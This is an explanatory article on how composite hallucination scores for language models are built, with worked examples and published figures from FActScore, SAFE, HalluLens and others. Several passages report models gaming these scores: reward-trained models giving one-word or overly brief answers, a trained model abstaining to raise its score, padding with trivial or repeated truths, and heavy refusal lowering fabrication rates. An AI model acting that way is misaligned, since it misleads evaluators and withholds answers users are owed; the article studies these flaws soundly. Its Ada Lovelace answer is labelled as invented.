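# Composite scores for hallucination in generated text: how they are built and whether they measure what they claim

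## What a composite hallucination score counts

Large language models, the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT, sometimes write things that are wrong or made up, which researchers call hallucination. The survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (Alansari and Luqman, 2025) describes it as fluent, grammatical content that is inaccurate or unsupported by external evidence. A composite hallucination score is one number that an evaluator computes from several counts, such as the number of false claims, invented people or sources, and false assumptions the model accepted from a question. Many composites also count the opposite behaviour, such as phrases in which the model warns the reader or objects to the question. The score is usually averaged over hundreds or thousands of answers to describe a whole model.

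### Two senses of hallucination

Hallucination commonly means either that a model's text contradicts the world or that it departs from a source the user supplied. Surveys tend to call the first factuality hallucination and the second faithfulness hallucination. Alansari and Luqman give an example of the first, in which a model names Jeddah as the capital of Saudi Arabia instead of Riyadh. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Cossio, 2025) gives an example of the second, in which an article reports that the US drug regulator approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019 and a summary claims that the regulator rejected it. An older pair of terms covers departures from a source. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source, while an extrinsic one adds something that the source neither supports nor refutes, and which may well be true.

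An answer can be a hallucination in one of these senses but not the other. In *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025) imagine a model that receives a passage placing Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street. Asked where Holmes lives, the model replies that he is a fictional character with no real address. A summarization researcher would probably mark this as a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, but a researcher in general question answering would not, because it is true.

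*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) treats hallucination and factual error as separate problems. It defines hallucination as inconsistency with the user's input or with the model's training data. A model whose training data ends in September 2023, and which therefore gives Tokyo as the latest Summer Olympics, is out of date but has not hallucinated. If a model reads a document that places the 2024 games on Mars, and answers "Paris" when the user asks what the document says, it has hallucinated, even though the games were held in Paris.

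Liu and colleagues would require every evaluator to declare a reference, which specifies what counts as true for the task, what the model could see, and which source takes precedence when two conflict. The evaluator then labels each claim true, false or unknown, and an answer counts as a hallucination if at least one of its claims is false. The third label separates false claims, which reliable evidence contradicts, from unsupported ones, for which the checker found no evidence but which may still be true. Liu and colleagues would not automatically call an unsupported claim a hallucination. *HALOGEN*, a large benchmark by Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues (2025), does so when the model is summarizing or simplifying a text, where it counts any fact that the text does not entail as a hallucination, even if the fact is correct.

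There is a similar split over cautious wording. *Language models should be subject to repeatable, open, domain-contextualized hallucination benchmarking* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2025) counts a statement as a hallucination only if it has no qualifying language, so adding "could be a sign of" changes the verdict. The annotators of *HalluScore* (2026), a question-answering benchmark, likewise labelled cautious answers "no hallucination". The wording of an answer can therefore affect its label, and so the score, before any formula is applied.

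### From prompts to a number

The evaluator first chooses prompts. HALOGEN has 10,923 across nine tasks. Some are ordinary requests, such as a biography or a summary of a news article. Others are requests that no truthful answer can fulfil, such as describing the famous meeting between Friedrich Nietzsche and James Watt, whose lives did not overlap. The mix affects the results, because a set full of trick questions gives a model far more chances to accept a false premise than a set of news articles does. The evaluator then runs each model on the prompts and keeps the answers. HALOGEN has about 150,000 answers from 14 models.

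The next step is detection, and each kind of event has its own detector. HALOGEN's software breaks an answer into small factual units and checks each one against a source that suits the task. It checks the code packages that a program imports against the Python Package Index, and the titles of cited papers against the Semantic Scholar database. For the impossible meetings, another language model, called a model judge, classifies the answer as confirming or denying that the meeting took place. Detecting caution or objection takes less computation with a phrase list, which is a fixed set of strings such as "there is no record of". The event is counted when an answer contains one of these strings.

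The evaluator counts the events and divides by a total, such as the number of answers or claims, and the choice of divisor can reverse a ranking. Suppose one answer has two false claims out of four and another has three out of thirty. The second is worse per answer (three against two), but the first is much worse per claim (50% against 10%). The evaluator must also decide how to treat refusals. Ravichander and colleagues average the share of unsupported units only over the prompts the model answered. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a test of 6,000 short factual questions, divides the number of wrong answers by the number of questions the model did not get right, including abstentions. On that measure GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, had a hallucination rate of 81%. It answered 39% of all questions correctly, so its wrong answers made up about 49% of the whole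 set (81% of the remaining 61%). Both figures are correct, but comparing one model's 81% with another model's 49% is uninformative when the benchmarks use different divisors.

Finally, the evaluator weights the components and adds them up. The choice of formula has large consequences, but any formula must give each component the right sign. If the score rises with the number of false claims, it must fall with the number of objections to false premises.

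### One answer, labelled

Take the question "In what year did Ada Lovelace win the Royal Society's Copley Medal for her notes on the Analytical Engine?" It has a false premise. Lovelace, the nineteenth-century mathematician, never won that medal; the first woman to do so was Dorothy Hodgkin in 1976. Suppose that a model answers as follows (the answer is invented for illustration):

> Ada Lovelace published her notes on Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine in 1843. She received the Copley Medal for them in 1844, when Sir Edmund Harcastle, who chaired the committee, praised her "rare mathematical imagination". She wrote most of the notes in the evenings. Some accounts may give a slightly different date for the award.

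| Phrase | Labels | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| published her notes in 1843 | true claim | Reliable sources confirm it. |
| received the Copley Medal for them | accepted premise, false claim, fabrication | The question took the award for granted, the record of winners contradicts it, and the event never happened. |
| in 1844 | false claim, fabrication | This is a precise date for an event that did not occur. |
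| Sir Edmund Harcastle, who chaired the committee | fabrication, unsupported claim | The man does not exist, and a checker who searches for him finds nothing. |
| praised her "rare mathematical imagination" | fabrication, unsupported claim | The quotation is invented, and again a search finds nothing. |
| wrote most of the notes in the evenings | unsupported claim | It is possible, but the checker finds no evidence either way. |
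| Some accounts may give a slightly different date | hedge, accepted premise | The caution concerns the date and still takes the award for granted. |

The seven phrases have thirteen labels in total. An evaluator who counts false claims, fabrications, unsupported claims and accepted premises equally gets eleven errors from six faulty phrases, and ten of those errors come from a single mistake about the medal. An answer that rejected the premise but misstated Lovelace's birthplace and year of death would get two. The gap is an accident of overlapping categories. A larger penalty could be justified, since an elaborate false story is arguably worse than two isolated errors, but the evaluator should choose it openly.

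A composite score can count the same sentence twice. *Hallucination Mitigation using Agentic AI Natural Language-Based Frameworks* (Gosmar and Dahl, 2025) builds its Total Hallucination Score from four components. One measures how often a text labels its content as fictional or hypothetical, and another measures how often the text explicitly frames its content that way. A sentence such as "this is a purely imagined scenario" can count toward both.

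A phrase list containing "may" would count the last phrase in the table as caution and lower the score, although the sentence expresses no doubt about the medal. Pushback, meaning words that challenge the premise or say that the request cannot be met, would look like "there is no record that Lovelace won the Copley Medal". Even good pushback can be hard to score, because it usually repeats the false claim in order to deny it. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) examines a related problem in systems where several models work together. An output in such a system may assert a wrong value or only report that another model gave it. An earlier version of the paper claimed that such reports contaminated the hallucination count. A re-score that separated the two did not support this claim on the revised version's outputs, which came from 13 hand-written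 scenarios, so it is still unclear how often the confusion matters in practice.

### Checking the labels against people

Detectors make mistakes, so evaluators compare them with human readers using a few standard statistics. Suppose people read 100 answers to questions that contain a false premise and find that 40 accept it. A model judge flags 50 answers, including 30 of the 40 that the readers found.

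Precision is the share of flagged items that really belong to the category, here 30 out of 50, or 60%. Recall is the share of the items in the category that the judge flagged, here 30 out of 40, or 75%. (In work on long answers "precision" often means something else, the share of an answer's claims that evidence supports.)

Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce. Judge and readers agree on 30 acceptances and 40 non-acceptances, which makes 70%. If both had labelled at random while keeping their own rates of flagging, they would have agreed on 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.6, or 50%, of the answers. So

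κ = (0.70 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.40,

where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

Correlation measures how closely two sets of numbers rise and fall together, on a scale from −1 to 1. Spearman's version uses only their ranks. If people rank four models A, B, C, D and a score ranks them B, A, C, D, the Spearman correlation is 0.8. Neither version measures whether the values themselves match. If a detector finds 2, 4, 6 and 8 false claims where people find 1, 2, 3 and 4, the correlation is 1 even though each of the detector's counts is double the human count.

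Published detectors vary a good deal on these measures. Ravichander and colleagues checked 100 units for each of three tasks and found agreement with human labels of 91% for summarization, 92% for simplification and 83% for the impossible meetings. These percentages are not corrected for chance. If 83 of 100 sampled answers had confirmed the meeting, a judge that labeled every answer "confirmed" would also have reached 83% agreement, with a kappa of zero. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025), a Google suite of factuality tests, reports missed contradictions and false alarms separately. Its judge for questions about images caught 78.3% of the contradictions that people had marked, and 63.4% of its alarms were right.

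### Why evaluators want one number, and what it hides

The choices and errors in the components are a reason to report their scores separately. Cheng and colleagues write that analyzing their four tasks separately gives the most complete insight, but their main leaderboard shows a single average because people want to compare models. OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Opus had nearly equal averages, 52.0 and 51.3. But on answers that had to stick to a supplied document, o3 scored 36.2 and Claude 62.1, and on questions from memory, o3 scored 57.1 and Claude 30.6. These two tasks correspond to the two senses of hallucination, and the average hides how differently the models performed on each.

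A ranking can also flatter a useless model. AA-Omniscience's index adds a point for a correct answer and takes one off for a wrong answer, with nothing for an abstention. As Jackson and colleagues acknowledge, a model that declined every question would have scored zero and come fourth out of 36. (No real model came near this; the lowest attempt rate was 42%.)

When Norman and colleagues applied the Total Hallucination Score to medical questions, a board-certified physician scored considerably worse than GPT-3.5 Turbo because the score penalized the way doctors talk to patients. His answers scored 14.93 for density of factual claims, against the model's 4.97. The physician, who replied "med school" when pressed for what he would cite if he had to, scored zero for references, against the model's 1.78.

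Evaluators also use a single score to check whether a fix worked, by comparing a model's results before and after the change. A drop in the score could mean fewer false claims, but it could equally mean shorter answers, more refusals or more disclaimers, and the total alone doesn't show which. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, found an example when they re-examined KnowRL, a published training method. The released model abstained on most questions of a standard factual quiz, and its score on the quiz rose automatically because the metric excludes refusals.

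The most demanding use of a composite score is as a training signal. Developers automatically reward a model for better scores over thousands of answers, and the model gradually shifts towards whatever raises the score. In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), models trained to make fewer errors learned to give overly brief or uninformative answers. Adding a component for detail has the opposite effect. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025), a model was trained on a score that gave detail a heavy weight alongside precision and relevance. It improved on both counted measures, producing 88% more factual claims than the original model with precision 22 points higher, but won only 45.7% of head-to-head comparisons with the original.

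Amatya and colleagues then retrained one base model with each of five such methods and tested the resulting models on a common benchmark. Except in two cases on long answers, none did significantly better than the base model. The rewards had mostly favoured format, length or brevity, and one of them led the model to answer long-form prompts with a single word.

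## Counting false claims

Long answers usually mix true and false claims. In *FACTSCORE*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) examined biographies written by ChatGPT and found an average of 4.4 pieces of information per sentence. In 40% of the sentences, Wikipedia supported some pieces but not others. They therefore broke the text into single claims, checked each one against evidence and reported factual precision, the share of claims that the evidence supports. Most later scores of this kind use the same method.

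### From an answer to a percentage

The evaluator uses a language model, called the splitter, to rewrite an answer as a list of short claims. In the invented answer where Ada Lovelace wins the Copley Medal, a fine-grained splitter would get three claims from the opening sentence: Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, she did so in 1843, and the engine was Charles Babbage's.

Each claim must then make sense by itself, because the checker will not see the rest of the answer. "She received the Copley Medal for them" becomes "Ada Lovelace received the Copley Medal for her notes on the Analytical Engine". Early splitters skipped this step. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) gives the example of "His notable film credits include The Game", a claim that one of these splitters extracted from a biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty. A search engine cannot identify who "his" refers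 to.

Some evaluators next discard statements nobody could check, such as opinions, advice and fiction. The Lovelace answer ends with a remark that some accounts may give a slightly different date. These evaluators would probably discard that too, so the model would get neither credit nor blame for the hedge.

Software then retrieves evidence for each remaining claim, either from a fixed source such as Wikipedia or from a web search. A second model, the verifier, reads the evidence and labels the claim supported or unsupported. The last step is a division:

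factual precision = supported claims / all claims

The sentence about the medal contains five claims (the award, the reason for it, the year, Harcastle's chairmanship and his praise), the one about working in the evenings contains one, and the opening sentence contains three. Three of these nine claims are supported, so the answer scores 33%.

### FActScore and its biographies

Min and colleagues gave three systems the prompt "Tell me a bio of" followed by the name of one of 183 people who have Wikipedia pages. They chose biographies because these consist mostly of specific, checkable statements, and Wikipedia because it covers people fairly well. For a single answer *y* and a model *M* they define

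f(y) = claims in y that the source supports / all claims in y

FActScore(M) = average of f(y) over the prompts that M answers

The formula rests on three stated assumptions: nobody could reasonably dispute whether the source supports a claim, every claim matters equally, and the source doesn't contradict itself. The second is the hardest to accept, because a wrong graduation year lowers the score as much as an invented criminal conviction.

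InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI model, split the biographies into claims, and people corrected the splits. Other annotators then labelled each claim supported, not supported or irrelevant, at a cost of about $4 per biography. Biographies written by InstructGPT scored 42.5%, those by ChatGPT 58.3%, and those by PerplexityAI, which searches the web before it answers, 71.5%. ChatGPT's score fell from 80% to 16% as its subjects became more obscure, so the overall score depends heavily on which people the evaluator chooses. Claims near the end of a biography were also wrong more often than those near the start.

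The 58.3% also depends on which claims the denominator includes. Annotators marked a claim irrelevant if it was unrelated to the person or, more often for ChatGPT, if it depended on an earlier false claim. Over all prompts, the published shares for ChatGPT are 50.0% supported, 27.5% not supported, 8.3% irrelevant and 14.2% abstentions. Dividing 50.0 by everything except the abstentions gives 58.3%, so irrelevant claims lower the score. Excluding them too would raise ChatGPT's score to roughly 65% and that of PerplexityAI, which often copied off-topic search results, from 71.5% to about 85%.

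Human labels are too expensive for routine use, so Min and colleagues also built an automatic version. InstructGPT splits the text into claims, a search tool retrieves Wikipedia passages, and a language model answers "True or False?" for each claim. They report an error rate below 2%, measured as the gap between the automatic and human scores for a whole system, but they reach it only by using different verifiers for different systems. The verifier that came within 0.4 points of the human score for ChatGPT missed PerplexityAI's by 9.9. The one that came within 0.1 points for PerplexityAI overrated ChatGPT by 17.1, a larger error than the 8.3 points from labelling claims at random. Someone evaluating a new model has no human score to help them choose a verifier. Min and colleagues recommend scoring it twice, once with the verifier that did well on ChatGPT's biographies and once with ChatGPT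 as the verifier, and reporting how closely the results correlate.

A verifier's total can also be close to correct when many of its labels are wrong. If it accepts 15 unsupported claims out of 100 and rejects 15 supported ones, its score is exactly right even though 30 of its labels are wrong. Min and colleagues also found that ChatGPT was the better verifier of individual claims, but its totals were often further off because most of its mistakes were accepting unsupported claims.

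### Rewarding longer answers

Factual precision does not measure what an answer leaves out. GPT-4 and ChatGPT scored about the same, although GPT-4's biographies averaged 61 claims and ChatGPT's averaged 37. A model can raise its precision by stating only the two or three things it is most likely to get right.

SAFE, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator, which Wei and colleagues introduced in 2024, addresses this with a different formula. It also replaces Wikipedia with web search, so that it can handle subjects other than biography. *ElementCheck* (2026) describes it as a language-model agent that splits the answer, issues search queries for each fact and judges the results. Its formula, F1@K, combines precision with recall, which here means how close the answer comes to a target number of supported claims, K. If an answer has C claims, of which S are supported, then

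P = S / C

R = min(S / K, 1)

F1@K = 2PR / (P + R), or 0 when S = 0

Suppose K is 26, the value Song and colleagues used for biographies. A cautious biography has 20 claims, 18 of them supported. Its precision is 0.90, its recall is 18/26, or 0.69, and its F1@K is 0.78. A longer biography has 40 claims, 28 of them supported. Its precision is only 0.70, but its recall is 1 and its F1@K is 0.82. The longer biography scores higher even though it has 12 unsupported claims and the cautious one has 2.

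Guessing can also raise the score. When S is below K, the formula simplifies to 2S / (C + K), so adding one more claim raises the expected score whenever that claim's chance of being supported is greater than half the current score. The cautious biography, which scored 0.78, would gain on average from a claim with a 40% chance of being supported. This may be acceptable in a general measure of answer quality, but it is odd in a component of a hallucination score.

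K has no natural value. Song and colleagues set it to the median number of claims in the answers of all the models they tested, so adding a few models whose answers contain many claims lowers the recall of the others. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses the median number of supported claims, which cannot be higher and is usually lower. If this brought K down from 26 to 18 in the example, the cautious biography would score 0.95 and the longer one would stay at 0.82, reversing their order. The effect of length also appears in published results. Song and colleagues tested two versions of GPT-3.5. The one that wrote about 9 sentences per answer averaged 43.5 and the one that wrote about 16 averaged 56.0, a difference they attribute to recall.

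VeriScore, by Song and colleagues, keeps F1@K but changes how claims are chosen. SAFE uses FActScore's splitting prompt, which was written for biographies and extracts everything, including "3.2 is a number" and "I am 1000% better". SAFE has a filter for irrelevant claims, but when Song and colleagues ran it on five texts, it removed 11% of 211 claims, and 58% of the removed claims were relevant. VeriScore's splitter extracts only verifiable claims, each describing one event or state with details such as its time and place. Its input includes the neighbouring sentences, so it can replace pronouns in the same step.

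Three annotators compared the lists of claims produced by SAFE and VeriScore, and preferred SAFE's in only 26 of 360 judgements. The test somewhat favoured VeriScore, because the annotators were looking for the list with the least unverifiable content and SAFE ran without its filter. Better evidence for VeriScore is that its splitter found far fewer claims per sentence in short stories (0.03) than in continuations of non-fiction books (2.31), as one would hope.

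### Padding an answer with trivial truths

A model can also improve its score by adding claims that are true but worthless. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *CORE* that a biography of Joe Biden could repeat "Biden is a human" ten times and have a factual precision of 100%. Unless the evaluator removes duplicates, 26 copies would also earn a perfect F1@K score when K is 26.

Jiang and colleagues measured the effect that the Biden biography illustrates. They wrote two kinds of bad biography for five people, one full of obvious statements and the other full of repetition. They used these as examples to generate many more, then trained two models to write in each style: Mistral-7B, a small open model from 2023, and GPT-2, a much weaker one from 2019. The table gives the factual precision of the models' biographies, with and without the filter that Jiang and colleagues propose.

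| Biographies | FActScore | FActScore with Core |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral, normal | 54.0% | 49.6% |
| Mistral, obvious statements | 83.0% | 36.2% |
| Mistral, repetition | 78.0% | 21.9% |
| GPT-2, obvious statements | 82.2% | 0.7% |
| GPT-2, repetition | 35.4% | 5.4% |

GPT-2 scores 28 points higher with obvious statements than Mistral does normally, while conveying almost nothing. Repetition helps GPT-2 much less, presumably because a model has to know at least one fact about a person before it can repeat it. Inflating scores was no harder under SAFE, where Mistral's precision rose from 61.7% to 84.8% with obvious statements and to 80.6% with repetition.

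In another experiment, Jiang and colleagues falsified about half of the supported claims in ordinary biographies and appended sentences from the padding models. With enough padding, the corrupted biographies scored higher than the originals on plain FActScore.

Core, the filter, sits between the splitter and the verifier. It uses a model that judges whether one statement follows from another. If either of two claims follows from the other, Core keeps at most one of them, which takes care of repetition and paraphrase. To deal with obvious statements it gives each claim *c* a weight,

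w(c) = −log P(c | trivial claims)

where the trivial claims are things that are true of anyone who could be the subject of a biography, such as that the person exists or breathes. A claim that is 99% likely on that basis has a weight of 0.01. One that is 5% likely has a weight of 3.0. Core selects the compatible set of claims with the highest total weight, subject to a minimum share of them actually following from the text, and excludes claims that follow from the trivial ones. Only the selected claims go to the verifier, so "Biden is a human" earns nothing however often it appears.

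The weights also lower the score of a model that asserts every possible outcome. A splitter might divide "the coin lands heads and tails" into two claims, one of which must be true, so the model would score 50%. Core keeps the combined claim, which is false, so the model scores zero.

With the Core filter applied, the padded texts scored below the normal ones in every subject area that Jiang and colleagues tried. They judged the filter by this result and did not compare its scores with human ratings of the same texts, so the accuracy of the filtered scores is less clear. Core also lowers the scores of normal answers by varying amounts. Mistral's normal biographies lost 4.4 points on FActScore, and its medical answers lost 12.1 on SAFE.

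### Where one claim ends and the next begins

Different splitters can give different scores even to honest text. A coarser splitter would treat the opening sentence about Lovelace as a single claim, because its parts describe one event. It might also treat the award, its reason and its year as one claim. With the chairmanship, the praise and the evenings, that makes five claims. One of the five is supported, so the answer's score falls from 33% to 20%.

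*TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) gives the example of a text stating that France is in Europe and that, as of 2026, it has 64.5 million inhabitants excluding the overseas departments. VeriScore extracts two claims from this text, while RefChecker, which breaks sentences into subject, relation and object, extracts four. If only the year were wrong, the text would score 50% with VeriScore and 75% with RefChecker.

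The finer split seems fairer here, but it can remove context that a claim needs. One of RefChecker's four claims is that France has a population of 64.5 million. It omits the year and the exclusion of the overseas departments, so a verifier could reject it using a reliable source that includes them. TriQua keeps the modifiers attached to the main statement during verification, then scores the statement and each modifier separately. It also counts each part only once. Otherwise, a sentence about the two trophies Ronaldo won at Corinthians might produce the fact that he played for the club two times over, once for each trophy.

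Some claims cannot be split into smaller claims without losing part of their meaning. Song and colleagues discuss the statement that winning a 1968 karate championship solidified Chuck Norris's reputation as one of the world's best martial artists. A checker can confirm that he won and that he had the reputation, and still not know whether the win strengthened the reputation. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, found no criterion in the literature it covers that guarantees splitting a claim will preserve its truth. It describes the evidence on whether splitting helps as mixed.

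Manual checks of how answers are split into claims have mostly been reassuring. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) reports a check of 410 claims from 15 answers, which found one that misstated the answer and 13 that made no sense without context. In *VetScore* (2026), a system for veterinary questions, 11 of 120 splits had a fault. Correcting those 11 changed their scores by an average of 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1, or 0.006 averaged over all 120. But a serious fault can turn a false claim into a true one. *DecMetrics* (2025) describes a splitter that changes a date of birth while copying it, so the verifier approves a date the model never gave.

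These checks establish that a split is faithful to the answer, but faithful splits of the same answer can produce different scores. Both splits of the Lovelace answer are faithful, and their scores differ by 13 points.

Direct comparisons of splitters give a wide range of results. In *CREDENCE* (2026), replacing the system's own splitter with a FActScore-style one lowered fact-checking accuracy on all five datasets, by 1.3 to 21.9 percentage points. The upper end probably overstates the effect on ordinary answers, because the test used compound claims, which are much shorter than ordinary answers, and compared a splitter designed for the task with one designed for biographies. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) helps explain the spread. It reports that the effect of finer splitting on verdicts depends on input length and verifier strength, so a splitter that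 works well in one pipeline may make verdicts worse in another.

The choice matters less on FActScore's own task. Liu, Thoma and Rettinger scored 157 of the ChatGPT biographies with three splitting methods and five recent open models. The correlations with the human scores were between 0.86 and 0.91, and the average error per biography was between 8 and 10 points. Errors of that size mostly average out over many biographies if they fall in both directions, but they are large for judging which of two answers is more accurate. The human scores are also not a neutral standard, because they depend on the way of splitting that InstructGPT proposed.

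### The same claims, another verifier

The verifier makes a bigger difference to the score. *OpenFActScore* (Lage and Ostermann, 2025) used four open models to label claims that people had already split and corrected for FActScore. Since all four models labeled the same claims, the differences in the scores come from the labels alone.

| Verifier | InstructGPT | ChatGPT | PerplexityAI |
|---|---|---|---|
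| Human annotators | 42.5 | 58.3 | 71.5 |
| Llama 3.1 | 45.3 | 56.7 | 62.5 |
| Gemma | 48.8 | 60.0 | 67.3 |
| Qwen | 42.8 | 49.7 | 52.6 |
| Olmo | 67.1 | 78.4 | 82.4 |

ChatGPT's biographies score between 49.7 and 78.4, depending on the verifier. All four verifiers rank the three systems correctly, but Qwen reduces the gap between the worst and the best from 29 points to 10.

Changing the splitter and the verifier together has a similar effect. GPT-4's biographies scored 73.1 and 59.9 in the two original FActScore pipelines and 50.1 in Lage and Ostermann's. That 23-point range is wider than the 17.5-point gap between GPT-4 and Alpaca 65B, a far weaker model, in the first pipeline. Lage and Ostermann emphasize that the scores of ten models correlate above 0.99 across pipelines and that the ranking stays the same. The ranking is nearly the same, but ChatGPT scores half a point above GPT-4 in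 one of the original pipelines and below it in the other two. Rankings of clearly different models therefore seem safe as long as everyone uses the same pipeline, but comparing FActScores from two publications is not safe unless both name the splitter, the verifier and the source.

Cost gives evaluators a reason to change the verifier. Song and colleagues paid $1,038 to score 400 GPT-4o answers with commercial models, then trained small open models to imitate the commercial ones. *VeriFastScore* (2025) trains a single model to extract and verify all the claims in one pass. That model was trained on VeriScore's output, so close agreement with VeriScore isn't evidence that it avoids VeriScore's mistakes.

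### When the evidence is missing

Most of the claims that lower a score may be unconfirmed rather than false. Song and colleagues had people compare 320 claims with the search results for each. The results supported 176 claims, contradicted 9, and were inconclusive for the other 135. Because contradictions were so rare, VeriScore labels both contradicted and inconclusive claims "unsupported". In this sample, 45% of the claims would count as unsupported, although the search results contradicted fewer than 3%.

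Song and colleagues then examined 15 of the unsettled claims. Two were too vague to check. The full web page showed that another was true, but the verifier uses only the short extracts from search results. The researchers searched further for the other twelve and found weak evidence against one. Some of the remaining claims may well be false, but the researchers could not tell which.

Scores commonly merge contradicted claims with unsettled ones. *DeepFact* (2026), which compares fact-checking systems, merges them and counts a sentence as unsupported if any claim in it is unsupported. FActScore also gives both kinds of claim the same label. When Min and colleagues reread 30 of PerplexityAI's unsupported claims, they found that 13 were each contradicted by a sentence in Wikipedia. Seven more were errors that they could recognise only by reading the whole page, often because it left out something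 it should have mentioned if true. Five were subjective statements, and three were labelling mistakes, typically where the fact was missing from the person's own page, though in one case it appeared on another page.

*DAHL* (Seo, Lim and colleagues, 2024) tests models on 8,573 questions that GPT-4 wrote from biomedical research papers. GPT-4o splits each answer into claims, and a model with web search labels them. If it labels even one claim "unknown", DAHL leaves the whole answer out of the average. This avoids penalizing a model for gaps in the evidence, but it also removes the answers that are hardest to check, which may have a higher rate of errors. The labeling model also tends to answer "false" or "unknown" when a claim has lost its context, as in "This patient is not aware of the procedure", which a human reader would interpret from the surrounding sentences.

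GPT-4o scored 0.94 on DAHL. On 99 answers, the automatic scores had a correlation of 0.55 with those of two human annotators, so they account for about 30% of the variation in the human scores. Seo and colleagues call this correlation moderate to strong. It is much weaker than the agreement on biographies, and it makes the automatic score a poor basis for deciding which of two medical answers is more reliable.

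### Shared names and silent models

A claim can also be supported by evidence about a different person with the same name. Suppose an answer states that Michael Collins flew on Apollo 11 and signed the Anglo-Irish Treaty in 1921. An American astronaut did the first and an Irish revolutionary did the second. Once a splitter separates the two statements, a web search confirms both, and the answer scores 100% even though it treats two men as one. Some newer splitters, including Molecular Facts and DnDScore, add enough detail to each claim to identify the person, but this only helps if the answer provides that detail.

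FActScore avoids most of the problem by checking each biography against its subject's own Wikipedia page. Jiang and colleagues followed FActScore in keeping only people with a single Wikipedia page. This makes the data cleaner, but results on these biographies cannot show how often the confusion happens elsewhere.

When a model declines to answer, there are no claims to count, so the score is zero divided by zero. FActScore and DAHL drop such answers. ChatGPT declined 14.2% of the biography prompts and InstructGPT 0.5%. Min and colleagues think declining probably raised ChatGPT's precision, and they recommend publishing the abstention rate and the average number of claims next to the score.

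F1@K is zero whenever an answer has no supported claims, so a refusal scores the same as an answer that is entirely false. A model that scores 0.8 on half of its prompts and declines the rest because it doesn't know the people concerned averages 0.4. So does a model that scores 0.8 on the same half and invents every claim in the rest.

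## Counting made-up facts

In the invented answer about Ada Lovelace, a checker can use the list of winners to refute the claim about the medal, but no reference work records that Sir Edmund Harcastle, the committee chairman, did not exist. The checker can only label the claim about him "unsupported", the same label it would give to a true claim about a real Victorian official whose papers nobody has digitised.

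A fabrication is an invented person, work, event, source or detail that an answer presents as real. Evaluators have reason to count fabrications separately from false claims, because a fabrication often doesn't contradict any true fact, and failing to find something in a search does not prove that the model invented it.

An evaluator can get around this in two ways. One is to ask about something that does not exist, so that any description of it must be made up. The other is to count only things that a public register ought to list, such as scientific papers, court cases and software packages, and look each one up.

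### Asking about things that do not exist

Bang and colleagues built two sets of invented names for HalluLens. For the first, they swapped words between real names of animals, plants, bacteria and medicines, producing names like *Penapis lusitanica*. They checked the results against a taxonomic database and a list of about 250,000 medicines, and kept 2,000 names in each category. For the second set, they had language models invent businesses, events and products, such as a Hong Kong bookstore named Storyhouse. Models often recognise their own inventions as fictional, so two models proposed names and a third combined them. They then searched the web and removed any name already in use, leaving 1,950.

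The questions are ordinary requests for information, such as "Can you describe the printer from the JetPrintIMIO brand?" A model judge, which agreed with people on about 95% of answers, decides whether each answer treats the invented thing as real. The score is

false acceptance rate = answers that treat the invented thing as real / all answers

The table shows the rates for five of the 13 models, all from 2024. The last column comes from a different HalluLens task, which uses questions that can be answered from Wikipedia.

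| Model | Recombined names | Invented businesses, events and products | Refusals on answerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 11.5% | 2.3% | 56.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.8% | 6.6% | 83.1% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 60.5% | 13.4% | 56.7% |
| GPT-4o | 65.9% | 18.7% | 4.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 94.7% | 78.0% | 7.8% |

All 13 models accepted more of the recombined names than of the invented businesses, events and products. (This is what the paper's table shows, although its discussion states the opposite.) A likely reason is that the recombined names contain clues. *Lusitanica* means Portuguese, so a model can write a plausible sentence about where *Penapis lusitanica* lives from the name alone.

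The last column matters because a model can avoid fabrication by refusing almost everything. Llama 3.1 8B has the second-lowest rate in the table, but it refused 83% of the questions it should have been able to answer. Differences in refusal don't explain all the results, though. Claude 3 Sonnet refused answerable questions as often as Llama 3.1 405B but accepted five times as many recombined names.

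Refusals can also distort an average. Google's two Gemma models accepted none of the invented medicines, because they refuse to give information about any medicine, real or not. The larger Gemma model averaged 61% over the four categories of recombined names, which looks better than GPT-4o's 66%, but both average 81% when the medicines are excluded.

Each answer gets one verdict, regardless of how many made-up facts it contains. In one example, a Claude model described the non-existent *Koponeniella brandegeei* as a flowering plant native to Mexico, then added that this was about all it could confidently provide. That answer counts the same as three pages of made-up details about the plant. An evaluator who wants to measure the amount of fabrication would also have to count the made-up details in each answer.

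### Two hundred invented species

Münch, Safaei and colleagues, in *Assessing LLM Knowledge Calibration for Microbial Taxonomy*, ran a narrower test on 57 models. The Helmholtz Centre for Infection Research in Germany hosts the results. The researchers made up 200 names of bacteria, 50 by each of four recipes:

- two English words (Blue Apple)
- two Latin words (*Corpus magnum*)
- a real genus with an invented species (*Escherichia phantasmus*)
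- an invented genus with a real species name (*Pseudobacterium coli*)

The models chose a label for the level of knowledge about each of these bacteria and did not have to describe them. Each label earned a fixed number of points.

| Answer | Points |
|---|---|
| "NA" (no information) or a refusal | 3 |
| Limited | 2 |
| Intermediate | 1 |
| Extensive | 0 |

A model's score is its average points per question. It ranges from 0, for a model that always claims extensive knowledge, to 3, for one that never claims any. A higher score therefore means less hallucination, the reverse of a false acceptance rate.

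Münch and colleagues also report simple percentages. If only "intermediate" and "extensive" answers count as hallucinations, the rates range from 0–0.5% for the best models to about 65% for the worst. If "limited" answers are included as partial hallucinations, the range becomes roughly 0.5% to 92%.

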